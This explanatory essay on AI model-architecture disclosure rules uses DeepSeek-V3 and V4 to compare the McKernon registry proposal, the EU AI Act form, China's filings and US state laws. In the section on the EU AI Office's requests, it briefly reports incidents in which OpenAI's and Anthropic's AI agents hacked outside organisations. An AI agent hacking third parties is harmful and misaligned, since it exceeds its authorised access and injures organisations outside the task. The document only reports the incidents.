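# How much of an AI model's architecture a disclosure rule should ask for

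## What a model's architecture is and how finely it can be described

The architecture of an AI model is the design of its neural network, meaning the kinds of layers it has, how they are arranged, and how data passes through them. Some laws and proposals require AI developers to describe this design. The European Union's AI Act obliges the developer of a general-purpose model to document "the architecture and number of parameters" and to give this information to the companies that build products on the model. In *AI Model Registries*, a proposal for national databases of advanced models, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) note this requirement and find it unclear how detailed the description has to be. An architecture can be described by the single word "transformer" or by a complete set of program files, which reveals far more.

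### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of many simple units, called nodes, and the connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, and training adjusts these numbers until the network's output is good. Engineers call the numbers weights or parameters, and usually measure a model's size by how many it has. The nodes are arranged in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next.

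Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. An attention layer updates each token's numbers using information from other tokens in the text, so that the numbers for "it" come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. A transformer is a network that alternates these two kinds of layer. Developers usually count one attention layer plus one feed-forward layer as a single "layer". By that count, a transformer with "61 layers" has 61 of each kind, which matters for any rule that asks how many layers a model has.

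A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large feed-forward network of an ordinary transformer with many small ones, called experts. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast such models can run, explains that a routing network scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only a few of them, and that the model then adds up their outputs. Such a model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters, the ones used for any single token, determine most of the computing work.

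A modality is a type of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images or audio. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, describes a model that takes in images and text but produces only text. External retrieval means looking up information in a store outside the network while answering, such as by searching the web. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot appends a special marker to a user's question, and the model's response to that marker determines whether a search is necessary. A form that simply asked about "memory" would get muddled answers, because external retrieval is easy to confuse with memory inside the network. V4.1-Flash, for instance, has a lookup module with 196 billion parameters and reads only a small part of them at a time, but the module is part of the model, so using it is not external retrieval.

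### What the architecture leaves out

An architecture is a design, and a working model needs four other things. The configuration is the exact numbers and settings that fix the design, such as the width and the number of experts. The weights are the values that training produces. The training data is the material the developer trains the model on. The training method is the procedure, including the order of the stages and the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

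The separation between architecture and weights is the sharpest of these. By mid-2025 DeepSeek had released six models with the same architecture, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). Their different weights made one a general-purpose language model and another a specialist in proving theorems in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

Architecture is harder to separate from training method. McKernon and colleagues define architecture broadly enough to include how the components are trained. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4, a short public fact sheet, lists the Muon optimizer under "Model architecture", although an optimizer is an algorithm that adjusts weights during training and is not part of the finished network's design. A developer filling in a form in good faith may therefore disclose more than the form's drafters meant, or leave out something they wanted. The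 narrower definition, which covers only design, is more useful here because it separates details that differ greatly in how much they help a competitor.

### One model at five levels of detail

DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because its whole design and its weights are public. DeepSeek released it on December 26, 2024, followed it with V3.1 and V3.2 in 2025, and released a preview of its successor, DeepSeek-V4, on April 24, 2026. V4 is also public and keeps much of V3's design, but its attention layers are considerably more complicated.

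The levels of description, from least to most detailed, are the architecture family, named features, the kinds and number of layers, the full configuration, and the code and weights.

#### Architecture family

The coarsest description of V3 is "a transformer". An expert learns from this that the model relies on attention, unlike, say, a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back over all of it. The label rules out some designs but very little else, and someone who wanted to rebuild V3 would still lack practically everything they needed. It does not even reveal what kind of task a model performs. McKernon and colleagues give the examples of GPT-3, which writes text, DALL-E 2, which makes images, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, all of which rely on attention.

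#### Named features

A fuller description names the main design choices. The abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is nearly an ideal example. It describes V3 as a mixture-of-experts language model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and names its type of attention, multi-head latent attention. It also names two techniques that belong at least partly to training: a way of spreading tokens evenly over the experts, and an objective that has the model predict several upcoming tokens instead of one.

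These names are informative to a specialist. While a transformer generates text, it keeps a record of every earlier token (its "keys" and "values") so that the attention layers can refer back to them, and in long texts this record takes up a lot of memory. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains that latent attention stores a compressed version of the record and reconstructs the full one when the model needs it. The balancing technique is meant to stop the router from favouring a handful of experts, which would leave most of the model's parameters idle. A reader who knows that V3 uses both techniques can infer that DeepSeek designed it to be cheap to run for its size.

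DeepSeek's model card for V4 is a real disclosure at this level. It names the experts, two new kinds of attention and a modified form of the connections between layers. It also gives the modality (text), the longest text the model can handle (a million tokens), and the total and active parameters for both versions. It gives no layer counts or widths. Someone rebuilding V3 from only an equivalent card would know which techniques to read up on, but not how many layers to build, how wide to make them or how many experts to put in each.

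#### Kinds and number of layers

V3 has 61 layers, all with latent attention. The first three have ordinary feed-forward networks and the other 58 have experts. From this the reader knows the model's depth, meaning how many steps each token goes through in sequence, and which layers have experts.

The layer count alone doesn't distinguish the model from its successor, since V4-Pro, the successor's larger version, also has 61 layers. The two differ in their kinds of layer. V4-Pro has experts in all 61, and after its first two layers it alternates between two types of attention. One compresses the record of earlier tokens moderately and then reads only selected parts of it, while the other compresses the record far more heavily and reads all of it. Someone rebuilding the model from this level of description would know the kinds of layer and their order, but not their sizes.

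#### Full configuration

The configuration gives the model's measurements. The *DeepSeek-V3* page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the software to run them, documents 34 settings for V3, a few of which concern running the model more than its design. The main settings appear below beside those of V4-Pro, with figures from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-V4*.

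| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Width | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads per layer | 128 | 128 |
| Experts that process every token | 1 | 1 |
| Experts the router chooses from | 256 | 384 |
| Experts it chooses for each token | 8 | 6 |
| Inner width of each expert | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion |

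(Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation, each of which can pick up a different relation between tokens.)

With these numbers an expert can calculate details that the names alone don't specify, such as how much storage latent attention saves. The term "latent attention" would fit a five-fold saving just as well as V3's, which is about 57-fold. Ordinary attention with V3's 128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores 576, made up of 512 for the compressed record and 64 for the token's position.

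DeepSeek-V3's configuration also determines exactly how many parameters the model contains and where each one goes. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) uses it to calculate the dimensions of the model's weight matrices. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million parameters in total. With 257 experts in each of 58 layers, the experts contain some 656 billion parameters, which is 98% of the whole model.

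The configuration file does not give the values of the model's weights. Hugging Face warns in its documentation that starting from a configuration file "does not load the weights associated with the model". The software creates a V3 with the correct dimensions but fills it with random values, so its output is gibberish. To make it work, a developer would need training data, a training method and a lot of computing. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, then refined it on worked examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens what scores well. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 58 days on a cluster of 2,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* discloses much of the method and the volume of data, but does not include the data itself.

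#### Code and weights

The weights and the code that runs them are the only files needed to use the model. Hugging Face estimates that two machines with eight H100 chips each are more than enough to run V3. Anyone with the files can also copy the model, study it, or train it further for a new purpose.

Two programs can implement the same architecture with very different efficiency, and a description of the architecture would not distinguish them. For example, Hugging Face says its own version of V3 computes attention in a "naive" way ("so not really" latent attention) and invites programmers to improve it.

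Even at this level, part of the model's history stays hidden. The weights result from the training data but do not include it, so someone who has them can copy V3 without being able to retrace how DeepSeek made it. "Replication" can mean copying a model, which requires the weights, the configuration and running code, or rebuilding it from scratch, which requires the configuration, the data, the method and the chips. For rebuilding, an architecture description supplies at most the configuration.

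### The readers and the two limits

How much the description can safely contain depends partly on who reads it. A regulator wants to compare models and interpret other figures in a developer's filing, such as a count of 1.6 trillion parameters, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether all of them are active or only 49 billion. A downstream provider, the company that builds a product on someone else's model, needs to know what data the model accepts and, if it runs the model itself, what hardware that takes. The public includes researchers and journalists, but also every competitor. A rule could ask for different detail for different readers, with a configuration in one filing and named features in another.

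McKernon and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit on how much a developer should write. The description must contain enough for an expert to distinguish the model from similar ones, but not enough to replicate it or to reveal trade secrets that would significantly help competitors. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. The upper limit hardly matters for an open-weight model such as V3, because anyone can already download its configuration. It does matter for models whose developers publish neither weights nor configuration, and the dispute there is over which of the five levels, if any, satisfies both limits.

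## The case for a middle level of detail, given to a regulator in confidence

McKernon and colleagues recommend a level near the middle of the five. Developers would report the main features of a model's design and its number of layers, but not the rest of its configuration, to a government registry that the public cannot read.

The registry is deliberately modest. Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, but would not need a licence or have to meet a safety standard. Each entry would hold eleven kinds of information, including a description of the architecture, the number of parameters, the computing used in training, the amount and type of data, and the results of any tests the developer has run. McKernon and colleagues also want governments to leave out anything they cannot clearly link to the registry's purposes, such as monitoring advanced models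 and enforcing rules on them. Governments would therefore request a detail of a model's design only if it served one of those purposes.

### What the developer would write

McKernon and colleagues would require a description of the model that is at least "sufficient for an expert in the field to distinguish it from similar models", to which they add "with different performance or functions". The addition narrows the duty, because a developer need not distinguish its model from one that does the same work equally well. The description must not be "so detailed as to allow replication of the model" or include "trade secrets that could significantly advantage competitors". The proposal also lists what the developer has to cover within these limits.

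They start with the general type of architecture, such as transformer or mixture of experts, and "any significant innovations or departures from standard architectures". The type helps a regulator interpret the model's other figures, and the departures show where experience with earlier models may mislead. The developer withholds the settings that make an innovation work well. For example, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a method of spreading tokens evenly over the model's experts. Each expert has a bias that affects how often the router picks it, and after every training step the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. An entry would mention the method but not the size of the adjustment, which was 0.001 for most of the training.

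The developer would also report the number of layers and their types, "without disclosing precise configurations". The regulator would learn the model's depth and which layers have experts, but not the width, the number of attention heads, or the number and size of the experts. The paper's own description of GPT-3 as a text-generating transformer with "a single stack of 96 layers" suggests the intended level of precision.

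The developer must also disclose whether the model uses external memory or retrieval. This matters to a regulator because a model that looks things up can give answers that its training data did not contain, and a test of the network alone would miss them. The developer can keep private what the store contains and how the search works. However, the requirement refers to "the model", and retrieval is often part of the product around it. DeepSeek's public explanation of its models lists retrieval among the company's ways of reducing false answers, but the V3 network has no retrieval component. DeepSeek could truthfully answer "no" for the network and "yes" for a service that adds search.

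Finally, the developer states which types of data the model takes in and produces. A regulator can then work out which risks to ask about. For example, a model that produces only text cannot imitate someone's voice. These data types are probably the least sensitive item on the list, because developers advertise them and anyone with access to the model can check them. The entry leaves out how the model turns an image into numbers it can process.

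### A specimen entry for DeepSeek-V3

Under these rules DeepSeek could describe V3 as follows.

> DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts transformer that takes in text and generates text one token at a time. All 61 layers have attention. Three have ordinary feed-forward networks and 58 have experts, with a router that picks a few experts for each token. The design departs from a standard transformer in three ways. Latent attention compresses the record of earlier tokens to save memory. The router spreads work evenly across the experts mainly by adjusting a bias for each one, with almost no penalty for imbalance during training. An extra module, which the model can run without, is trained to predict one further token. The model has no external memory and does not retrieve outside information.

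The entry omits the parameter counts because the registry lists them separately. It also omits nearly every number in V3's configuration, including how far latent attention compresses the record and how many experts the router picks. Most of the entry is explanation that a specialist could reconstruct from the names of the techniques.

V3 is only an illustration, since it would probably not have to register. McKernon and colleagues suggest including models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token. That is roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. V3 is also below the suggested thresholds for data (10¹⁴ tokens) and active parameters (10¹²). It would have to register under a lower threshold of 10²³ operations only if it counted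 as high-risk, for instance because someone had shown that it makes cyberattacks easier.

### Reasons for asking, and the difficulties

One of the two reasons McKernon and colleagues give for including architecture is that it provides context for size and computing. A regulator who assumed that all of V3's parameters were active would expect its training to have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a developer reporting 3.3 × 10²⁴ would seem to have left out most of its computing. Knowing that V3 is a mixture of experts would explain the difference, but so would the number of active parameters, which the registry also asks for. The case for describing the architecture is stronger where a design makes a model better for its size, because no parameter count can show that. McKernon and colleagues point out that a smaller model with a more efficient architecture might outperform a larger one.

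Their other reason is that design changes can shift capability dramatically. DeepSeek's own experiments offer some support. The company trained two versions of a model with 228.7 billion parameters on the same 578 billion tokens, one with the older way of balancing the experts and one with the new. The new method raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the score fell from 68.3 to 67.2. A registry that recorded only size, data and computing would have shown two identical models. The gains were moderate rather than dramatic, but several such changes in one model could add up.

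The same argument is also a reason to ask for less detail. If a design can make models much more capable, a description of it would help anyone who wants to build such a model. McKernon and colleagues conclude that administrators should be "extremely cautious" about what they store.

The paper acknowledges that an architecture field would be hard to run. Developers could describe training data by ticking categories on a list, such as text, video or genetic data, but the paper considers a drop-down list untenable for architecture because the differences that matter are too technical to simplify. That leaves free text, which officials would struggle to verify and developers might keep vague. Designs also change quickly. The paper's example is the move from recurrent networks, which process text in sequence, to transformers, and then to the many variations on the transformer. Any fixed set of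 categories would need frequent revision, so the paper recommends periodic reviews of the requirement.

Architectural details are also commercially sensitive. A competitor that learned the details of a new design could copy or improve on it, and the authors expect developers to be extremely protective. Secrecy and the upper limit on detail are both meant to address this concern.

### Who could read the entry

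Only approved people within the government would have access. The public could use a search portal to see whether a developer has registered a particular model, but not what the entry contains. The portal is mainly for enforcement, since McKernon and colleagues want to require businesses to check that any model they use is registered if it meets the criteria, and to fine businesses that don't check. Unlike under the EU's AI Act, a downstream provider would learn nothing about the model's architecture.

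Besides commercial harm, the paper raises the concern that published details could encourage developers to race each other and neglect safety. It also argues that a private registry would be more practical because it would be quicker to set up and would meet less resistance from AI companies.

The obvious reason to limit what the entries contain, even if they are secret, is that governments lose data. In their discussion of hardware, McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. A thief who stole the specimen entry above would still lack V3's configuration. Someone who trusted the government's security more could argue for filing the full configuration, but would have to explain what the regulator would do with it.

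Developers would have to confirm twice a year that their entries are still accurate, or correct them. McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly updates, which a US agency was proposing at the time, would be too burdensome, and that yearly updates would leave entries out of date. They would let a developer group similar models into a family and give full details only for the most capable one. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous best by 20% in size, training compute or data, or by a similar margin in a test of dangerous capabilities.

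A change of architecture is not on that list. A developer could replace the attention layers of a registered model, keep its size, data and computing the same, and submit only the new version's name. A jump in dangerous capabilities would in principle trigger a full entry, but according to the proposal, reliable tests for this do not yet exist. The gap is odd because the proposal justifies the architecture field partly on the grounds that design changes affect capability.

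### Problems with the wording

A layer count is part of a configuration. The first sentence under "Model Hyper-Parameters" in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives both the number of layers and the width. Under the proposed rule, DeepSeek would have to file the layer count but could withhold the width. McKernon and colleagues presumably mean "precise configurations" to cover the settings inside each layer, but they don't say so, and a cautious lawyer could read the phrase as a reason to leave out the layer count too.

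For an ordinary transformer, moreover, the number the developer files gives away the one it withholds. In the conventional design, the attention part of each layer has about 4 × width² parameters and the feed-forward part about 8 × width². The whole model then has roughly

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width².

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, so its width should be about √(175 billion ÷ (12 × 96)), or 12,300. OpenAI published a width of 12,288. The registry would accept a parameter count that is off by up to 10%, but that error would change the estimated width by only about 5%. The calculation fails for V3, because most of its parameters are in the experts and the entry does not include their number or size. The rule would therefore, apparently unintentionally, protect the width of a mixture-of-experts model much better than that of a conventional one.

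"Significantly advantage" has no definition either. It could mean money, months of research saved or better test scores. Whether a detail gives such an advantage may also change over time. Before DeepSeek published its work on latent attention, a line about compressing the record of earlier tokens might have pointed a competitor towards a large saving in memory. Now that the method is public, a competitor would learn nothing from the same line.

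A more serious problem is that the two limits can conflict. McKernon and colleagues observe that many models share a coarse architecture and that many of the most advanced are "distinguished by cutting-edge design". For those models, the feature an expert needs to tell them apart may be the one the developer most wants to hide. The lower limit would then require a disclosure that the upper limit forbids, and the proposal does not settle which takes precedence. Since the registry is confidential, it would be reasonable to give the lower limit precedence, at least as far as naming the feature, but a drafter would have to write that into the rule.

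McKernon and colleagues also don't name anyone to judge whether a description meets either limit. The numerical fields have margins of error (10% for parameters and computing, 5% for data), so an independent measurement could show that a figure is wrong. For the architecture field, they mention only "an expert in the field", who could be an official, an outside academic or an employee of the developer. They do want a government agency to run the registry with little outsourcing, partly to build up technical expertise. But the developer knows best which details are secret and valuable, and without a named judge it would in practice set the upper limit for itself. For example, it could describe its model as "a transformer with proprietary improvements" unless someone objected.

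### China's algorithm filing

China has operated a filing system with a confidential part and a public part since 2022. Its rules, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must file its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it intends to publish. It must report any change within ten working days, a much tighter deadline than McKernon and colleagues' twice-yearly check. Officials who take part in assessments and inspections must keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential.

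The rules classify algorithms by what they do, such as generating content, recommending it to particular users, ranking it or dispatching workers, so an algorithm's "type" has little to do with its architecture. A transformer that writes text and a quite different network that makes images would both count as generative.

The filing system's user manual requires more detail, but not much more about design. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a field-by-field newsletter article on the manual, reports a limit of 200 characters for the description of the algorithm. The visible questions under "algorithm model" concern the data sets used in training, and no visible question anywhere in the manual concerns layers or the kind of network. The manual does not show what companies must enter under two other headings, on the algorithm's "tactic" and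 on its risks, so the full demand may be greater.

The public gets less detail than the regulator. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the first 30 published filings and found that most were a single page with six short answers, including one on the algorithm's fundamentals and one on how it operates. They judged that these answers contained almost no meaningful detail. For example, the social media company Weibo said it scored popular searches by adding search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplying the sum by a rate of interaction, which an outsider could have guessed. The self-assessments remain unpublished, and Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies hand over their code.

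These filings described recommendation systems, but China extended the filing duty to generative AI services in 2023. A Chinese legal study of the duty, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (Liu, 2025), finds that the required contents remain superficial, that officials check filings only for form, and that providers largely decide for themselves what to publish. DeepSeek's public explanation of its models is similarly general. It describes "multi-layered neural networks" with billions to trillions of parameters that predict the next token, and refers readers to the company's technical reports for more. The specimen entry distinguishes V3 from most other large language models in about 120 words, but nothing in DeepSeek's explanation itself does.

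China's experience suggests that a regulator can keep more information on file than it publishes. It offers little evidence on whether companies would describe an architecture well in confidence, because the visible parts of the form barely cover architecture. The published answers may be vague partly because they are written for the public, and the confidential ones could be better. But if officials only check that every box is filled in, as Liu describes, companies have little reason to be specific. Officials may also lack the expertise to demand more. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the regulator.

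## The case for asking for one general line, or for nothing

The European Union requires developers to describe their models' architecture, but its standard form recommends only 20 words for the description. The specimen registry entry for DeepSeek-V3 is about six times as long. California and New York leave architecture out of their disclosure laws. The argument for both approaches is that regulators learn more from how a model behaves than from how it is built, and can ask for design details if they need them.

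### What the AI Act requires

A developer's duty to document a model depends on who will read the documents. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, the developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. The developer must also prepare information for downstream providers. Two annexes list what these documents must contain.

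*Annex XI* (2024), which covers what developers must give the authorities, lists "the architecture and number of parameters" as part of a general description of the model, alongside its tasks, release date, modalities and licence. A later item requires a more detailed account of the design, including the reasons for the main choices. Developers have to provide only what is "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The European Commission's text of *Annex XII*, which covers what developers must give downstream providers, repeats the words about architecture and parameters but makes no allowance for size and risk. Neither annex defines "architecture" or specifies how detailed the description must be.

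The Act requires more for models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about three times what V3 took, is one of them. For these models, the second section of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* also requires, where applicable, a detailed description of the "system architecture" explaining how the software components feed into each other. This covers the programs around the model, such as a filter that screens users' questions or a tool that searches the web, rather than the design of the network. A developer could describe all of these programs thoroughly without describing the network's layers.

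Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both sets of documents if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. Publishing the architecture is little extra burden for these developers, since their configurations are already public.

### The form

In July 2025 the Commission released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani, combines the two annexes into one form, the *Model Documentation Form*. The form has fields on a model's design, with a separate tick for each kind of reader.

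| Field | What the developer enters | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | A general description, "e.g. a transformer architecture" (20 words recommended) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications | A general description of the key specifications, with rationale and assumptions (100 words recommended) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input modalities | Text, images, audio, video or other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
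| Maximum input size | A figure for each modality, if defined | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total parameters | A number with at least two significant figures | Yes | No | No |
| Range of total parameters | One of eight bands, from 1–500 million to over 1 trillion | No | Yes | Yes |

The form also covers the types of output and their maximum sizes, which downstream providers receive too.

For the authorities, "yes" means they can see the answer on request. The AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose, and the form limits it to items that are strictly necessary for its work. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Until someone asks, the completed form stays with the developer, so unlike McKernon and colleagues' registry, this system has no central database to steal. Officials who receive any of it must keep it confidential under Article 78 of the Act. Downstream providers should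 get their part without asking.

The form is looser than the Act in two places. Annex XII entitles downstream providers to the "number of parameters", but the form gives them only a range, which for V3 would be 500 billion to 1 trillion. Annex XI requires detail on the design, but the form requires only "basic insight into how the model was designed". A downstream provider could reasonably argue that the Act entitles it to the actual number of parameters. Oliver and Bommasani acknowledge in their chapter that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

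### DeepSeek-V3 on the form

DeepSeek would not have to fill in the form for V3 yet, and may never have to. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The open-source exemption might also cover V3. V3 is still a good test of how much of a model's architecture fits on the form, because its design is public.

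The shortest acceptable answer to the architecture question is presumably the form's own example, "a transformer architecture". A more helpful developer could use all 20 words:

> A mixture-of-experts transformer with latent attention, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small experts.

The field for design specifications has room for much more:

DeepSeek designed the model to be cheap to train and run for its size. It has 61 layers, 58 of them with experts. Only a few experts process each token, which saves computing. Latent attention stores a compressed record of earlier tokens, which saves memory in long texts. The router spreads work across the experts by adjusting a bias for each one, because a large penalty for imbalance would make the model worse. An extra module, which the model can run without, learns to predict one further token. DeepSeek assumes this helps the model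 plan ahead.

This is nearly everything in the registry entry, plus DeepSeek's reasons. So the European form can give the authorities more than one general line if the developer makes good use of the second field. But the form doesn't require the number of layers or the departures from a standard design, both of which McKernon and colleagues would make compulsory, and a developer could fill the 100 words with generalities about quality and efficiency.

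The form has no field for active parameters either, but the AI Office could work them out from two other fields, the computing used in training and the amount of training data, which it can get to two significant figures. For V3 these would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token,

active parameters ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 37 billion.

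Assuming V3 went through its training data about once, an official would know that only about one in 18 of its 671 billion parameters is active, even if DeepSeek had written nothing more than "a transformer". This supports the case for a short description, because ordinary figures already provide some of the context that McKernon and colleagues want from the architecture field. Downstream providers, however, receive neither figure and have to rely on the 20 words.

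### What changed between the draft and the final Code

The drafters considered asking for more. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which Oliver and Bommasani presented in March 2025, included a form with the same two fields of 20 and 100 words. A third field, only for models with systemic risk, was for a detailed description of the architecture, "specifying where it departs from standard architectures where applicable". This field had no recommended length and was close to McKernon and colleagues' request for significant innovations and departures. A section at the end of the form covered the system architecture.

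The final form omits both items, which makes the final Code look more lenient than it is. The drafters moved the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to Measure 10.1 of the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). It requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and of how the model fits into larger AI systems, and to give them to the AI Office on request. But the drafters dropped the wording about departures from standard designs, so developers now have more freedom to decide what "detailed" means.

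The draft only committed developers to answer downstream providers' requests for further information "in a timely manner", whereas the final text gives developers 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. However, the final text limits these requests to what a provider needs to integrate the model and comply with the Act, and it lets developers protect trade secrets.

### What the AI Office can demand, and what it has asked so far

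If the form is not enough, the AI Office has two further powers. One is in *Article 91*, which allows the European Commission to request the developer's documentation or "any additional information" needed to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The request must specify the information and a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could ask for V3's width or number of experts if it could explain why it needed them.

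The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API lets other programs use the model.) With the source code, the Commission can in principle go from a 20-word description to nearly the most detailed level of description. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left both powers unchanged.

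The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions. More than 30 companies received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

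The subjects officials have mentioned in public have little to do with architecture. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the first requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, describes questions about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. It adds that the AI Office sent them because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The letters are not public and may contain questions about design, but design has evidently not been the priority.

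高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for downstream providers to complain if they think a developer's technical documentation doesn't meet the Act's requirements. A company that receives only the words "a transformer architecture" could use the channel to find out whether the AI Office considers that enough.

### Laws and proposals without an architecture field

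California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report with each new model, but the report does not have to include the model's architecture or number of parameters. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, say how far outside evaluators took part, and publish a framework describing how they manage such risks. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish.

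New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it focuses on safety frameworks, published reports and serious incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It has no item on architecture. Under either law, the developer of a model like V3 but above the threshold would state that the model produces text, and would not have to disclose the rest of the design.

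Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, proposes an even shorter list on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Developers of base models would publish a fact sheet for users that could include, for example, the model's knowledge cutoff date, its release date, the languages it supports, the company's headquarters, links to the terms of service, and scores on standard benchmarks. Companies that adapt someone else's model would be exempt. Developers could publish more, and Perault expects some to compete on openness. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, which would have to comply with any stricter rule, so it has a financial interest in a short list.

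Perault's main argument is that the cost of complying with disclosure laws falls hardest on small companies. Because these laws punish mistakes, companies have to check every statement. Large companies have lawyers and policy teams for this, but a startup has to take people away from its product. If each US state had its own list of required disclosures, the startup would have to repeat the work for each. Perault concludes that disclosure rules can protect the large companies they were meant to control, and that a rule is worth having only if the public benefit clearly outweighs the cost to small firms.

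Perault also argues that many disclosure rules would violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Courts generally accept compulsory commercial disclosures if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess the risks of their services to children. Perault notes that the court applied the constitutional limits even to reports that only the government sees, so the limits would also apply to a confidential registry. But he is objecting to rules that make developers speculate about future harms or bias. A statement that a model is a transformer with 61 layers is factual and hardly controversial. The European form's request for "rationale and assumptions" might be easier to challenge, though it still concerns what the developer did and why.

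### Is the design worth asking about?

The best argument for leaving architecture out is that regulators care about what a model does, and its design is a poor guide to that. DeepSeek's six models shared a design, so an official could not have used a description of it to identify which of them specialised in proving theorems, but could have found out with a few test questions. Even when a design change does affect capability, as DeepSeek's new way of balancing experts did, officials can see the improvement in test scores without a description of the router. To understand the hacking incidents, the AI Office needed to know how the companies secured and monitored their agents, not how many layers the models had.

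This argument assumes the tests are good. A test finds only what someone thought to look for, and a novel design can be a reason to test for something new. The Code also relies on design to some extent. It lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe" to one they have already assessed, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Wikipedia notes that similar architecture is part of that judgement.

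The risk of leaks and the effort of compliance are weaker reasons for asking for nothing at all. A thief who stole the words "a transformer architecture" would gain nothing, so the risk of leaks is a reason to avoid keeping a registry of detailed designs, but not to prefer an empty field to a very general one. The effort is also small, since an engineer can write 20 words in a few minutes. Effort is a much stronger objection to the European form as a whole, which has dozens of fields and a recommended length of 400 words for the training process alone.

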